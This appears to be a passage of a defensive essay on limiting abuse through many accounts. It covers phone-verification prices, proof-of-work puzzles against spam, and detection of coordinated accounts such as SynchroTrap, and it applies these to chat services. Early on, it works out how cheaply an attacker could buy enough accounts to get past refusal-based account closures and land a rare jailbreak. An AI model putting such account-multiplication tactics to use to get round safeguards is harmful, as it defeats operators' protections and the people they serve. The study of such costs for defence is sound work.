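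The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge for one text-message verification on more than 500 platforms. The index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among them and gives a typical price of around 50 cents. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) gives national average prices for the year to July 2025. The table applies these averages to two attackers. One has a jailbreak that works once in 1,000 tries on a service that closes accounts after ten refusals, so 100 accounts give a 63% chance of success. The other wants to send a million e-mails through a provider that closes each account after 500.

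| Country of the phone number | One verification | 100 accounts for the jailbreak | 2,000 accounts for the e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 | $160 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 | $200 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 | $520 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 | $6,480 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 | $9,860 |

Storm's operators earned perhaps $4 per million pharmacy messages. At that rate, even an account bought at the lowest price, ten cents, covers its price only if it sends at least 25,000 messages before the provider closes it. If each account sends only 500, the mail would have to earn 50 times as much per message. That may be possible for mail from a trusted webmail provider, since Gmail let only about one in 14,600 of Storm's pharmacy messages into an inbox.

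These prices are hardly an obstacle for someone who wants a single dangerous answer. At 50 cents each, 300 accounts would cost $150 and raise the chance of success to 95%. Verifying the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 would have cost about $12,000. The slowest of six newer attacks against a per-account image detector needed 21 accounts, which would have cost $10.50.

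The real costs are higher, because attackers also need internet addresses and sometimes payment cards, and some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the buyer has to pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent verification costs $1.24 per working account with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. Blocking these numbers can therefore make accounts several times more expensive.

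If a service accepts phone numbers from every country, an attacker can verify accounts with numbers from the cheapest one. Across 61 national elections, verification prices rose in the month before the vote by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the difference to the fact that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so a foreign one looks out of place, whereas most readers won't notice if a Facebook account posting about a US election was registered in Russia. On a chat service, no other users see the number. The service could refuse numbers from countries where verification is cheap, but these include the United States and the United Kingdom.

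Governments can also raise prices. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Charging for each message

Requiring computation for each message would limit volume however many accounts the attacker has. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle that is moderately hard to solve but easy to check, an approach now called proof of work. In their illustration, solving takes ten seconds and checking takes a hundredth of a second. Someone sending one letter would hardly notice the delay, but sending a million copies would keep one computer busy for about 116 days.

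The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so the sender cannot reuse a solution for a second recipient. Dwork and Naor also made provision for bulk mail that recipients want. An authority would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and charge approved senders a fee to solve it for them. The fee could go to the recipients. Each user could also keep a list of frequent correspondents who don't have to solve a puzzle.

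In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be if every email required one. Using estimates of world email traffic, they calculated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which they exempted.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who pays about $1 a day for each machine and wants a modest income. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message, and they thought advertisers of high-profit goods could afford that again. To make spam unprofitable at that price, the puzzle must limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day. They then considered spammers who control a million infected computers. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to limit each of those computers to 250 messages a day.

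| | Spammer pays for machines | Spammer uses infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above the average honest sender | 8 times | 4 times |
| Honest customers above the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |

The margin in the first column would be 33 if everyone's computers were equally fast, but honest people have slower computers than a spammer would buy. Laurie and Clayton therefore divided it by four, the smallest ratio between fast and slow machines that any puzzle design had achieved. The ratio was far larger with ordinary puzzles, where ten seconds' work for a fast PC could take a Palm Pilot an hour. By Douceur's first result, the PC's owner could pose as 360 Palm Pilot owners.

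The last row comes from the mail logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. It understates the burden on customers, because spammers' machines can solve puzzles all day, while many people switch on a computer just before sending their mail. On an hourly count, the puzzles would have hindered 5% or 13% of customers, depending on the limit.

Laurie and Clayton assumed that about one spam message in 33,000 led to a sale. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign later made one sale per 12.4 million messages. With returns that low, a puzzle that took a third of a second per message would have ruined a spammer who paid $1 a day per machine, because it would have cost $4 per million messages. But Storm ran on other people's computers. With the same puzzle, its 31,000 workers could still have sent almost eight billion messages a day, over 20 times as many as the whole campaign sent.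 Proof of work therefore fails mainly because the spammer doesn't pay for the computers that do it. A chat service that charges per request has the same problem when attackers use stolen payment cards.

Adam Back, who invented the widely known hashcash puzzle system, objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only when a sender first contacts a stranger. In a mailing-list reply, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) conceded that such schemes might change the numbers but said they added many complications. He and Clayton had wanted to assess proof of work alone.

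Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), tried to make proof-of-work viable by tying the difficulty of the puzzles to the sender's reputation. New senders solve hard puzzles, then easy ones after sending several messages without detected spam. A detected spam message brings back the hard puzzles for a while. In Liu's simulation, a filter recognised 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and legitimate senders 52, which would let a legitimate sender's computer send about 1,660 messages a day instead of 250.

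The simulation gave every spam message the same chance of detection. A spammer who found wording that the filter always missed would keep a good reputation and could send every copy with the small amount of work required of reputable senders. Liu's scheme therefore works best against spam that the filter already stops. *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?*, an undated blog post, says its author had never seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton. Liu's paper doesn't fully refute them either, since it accepts that requiring the same work from every sender fails.

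### Linking accounts by what they do

If the operator can recognise that 500 accounts belong together, it can apply one limit to all of them. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which finds such groups on Facebook and Instagram. Attackers run many accounts from few machines and often have a deadline, such as a week to deliver followers to a customer, so their accounts tend to do the same things at about the same time.

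SynchroTrap first records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is something the attacker has few of or cannot avoid, such as an IP address or the page a customer has paid to promote. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period of each other, such as an hour.

The system then computes the Jaccard similarity of each pair of accounts, usually over a week of activity. If one account has 20 actions, another has 25, and 15 of them match, the similarity is 15/(20 + 25 − 15), or 0.5. The system links every pair above a threshold, and accounts connected through any chain of links form a cluster, so two accounts can be in the same cluster without sharing any actions.

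Facebook's security team discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because almost all accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. It made accounts in the remaining clusters pass a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, rather than closing them outright. It cancelled only those actions that matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster, which protected the honest actions of people whose accounts an attacker had stolen.

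In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts. In each of the three uses where Facebook already had other detectors, those had missed at least 70% of the accounts. Specialists checked random samples:

| Activity | Accounts found | Confirmed malicious in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 589,000 | 99.7% |
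| Logging in | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 120,000 | 100% |

These are excellent results, though 1% of 730,000 is still 7,300 people. The samples also don't show how many malicious accounts the system missed. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts came up a second time, since somebody had passed the challenge. In the app campaigns, about 64% of the reviewed accounts came from malware or from tricking their owners, so a ban would have punished the victims. (All the percentages in that breakdown are multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been very small.)

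Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits an attacker's actions on one object even with unlimited accounts, because the accounts must avoid being active in the same hours. They derive an upper limit on the number of such accounts from the number of ways to choose half of the hours in the period. For a week divided into hours, that is about 2 × 10^49, which is too high to constrain any attacker. Spreading actions over more time and more addresses is a more practical obstacle, because it costs money and may miss the customer's deadline.

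SynchroTrap also takes hours to process a day's activity, so it cannot stop the first messages of a campaign, but it can supply addresses and pages for faster filters to block. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that can identify accounts run by a botnet even if they have posted nothing malicious, so the service operator can act earlier.

### Newer detectors and innocent groups

Recent work mostly still links accounts through similar actions. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) warns against merging all kinds of action into one network. In a merged network, an attacker can hide each account's links to the rest of the group by making it perform many irrelevant actions alongside random users. Keeping a separate network for each kind of action makes this harder.

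*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares how accounts change over time. Accounts in the same campaign tend to change in very similar ways, for example when their operator gives them a new purpose. Genuine users change too, so similar changes across accounts are better evidence of a campaign than change alone.

The groups can be very large. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts that published 495 million posts on X between May 2024 and March 2026. Each account averaged about one post per day, far too few to trigger a rate limit.

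Coordination isn't always deceptive. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) grouped accounts by synchronised posting and found one cluster that TikTok had since suspended and another that seemed to be a marketing campaign. Timing alone could not show whether the campaign broke any rules.

Chat accounts don't follow or like anything, so an operator would have to use addresses, payment cards or prompt fingerprints as the shared objects. Comparing a week of activity would keep many curious users from being wrongly linked. If two people each send 50 prompts and share only one famous jailbreak, their similarity is 1/99. Two new accounts that have sent only that jailbreak would have a similarity of 1, so the operator should also require a minimum number of actions.

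Accounts belonging to employees who share an office network and a template are still hard to distinguish from an attacker's. Cao and colleagues do not reveal Facebook's thresholds, so other operators would have to work out for themselves which settings avoid flagging such groups.

### Identity checks and shared connections

An identity document comes closest to the trusted authority in Douceur's argument. Checks by phone companies already have some effect. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high price of a verification in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, though the price is still less than $5. Sellers can also get around stricter checks. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language shop that lists TikTok accounts already verified under China's real-name rules. The shop advertises accounts at about $3.20, though that price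 may not apply to the verified ones.

A document check also creates a record of who said what. People ask chat services about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and a thief could do far more harm with both identity documents and chat histories than with the histories alone. Liu raises a related concern about Microsoft's Penny Black project, in which a central server would issue a ticket for every e-mail. Depending on the design, Microsoft could learn who writes to whom, even inside competing companies.

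Suppose a service has a million honest users, and 2% of them have no valid identity document or refuse to hand one over. Checking everyone would exclude 20,000 people. If the service checks only accounts that behave suspiciously, and 1% of honest users do, it would exclude about 200. The second policy also collects a hundredth as many documents, but the attacker can keep using every account that hasn't yet looked suspicious.

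Limits on shared details, such as internet addresses, burden people by making them split one allowance. At Facebook, Cao and colleagues found that most internet addresses had fewer than 100 users a day, while a few had more than 100,000. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per address would hardly affect a household, but would allow each user of the busiest addresses less than one query every hundred days on average. Attackers also use shared addresses, including public access points and cloud services, so exempting them all would give attackers an easy way to avoid the limit.

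A limit of three accounts per payment card would exclude some members of a family of five that shares one card. Employers are easier to accommodate, because the operator can offer an organisation one contract with a common limit and a contact person. The operator can then treat 500 similar accounts as one customer and ask that customer about unusual traffic. Freelancers, students and people in shared housing have nobody to sign such a contract. For them, a low initial limit that rises with ordinary use seems fairer than a ban based on a shared address. Attackers can raise their limits in the same way, but they have to do it for every account and start again when the operator closes one.
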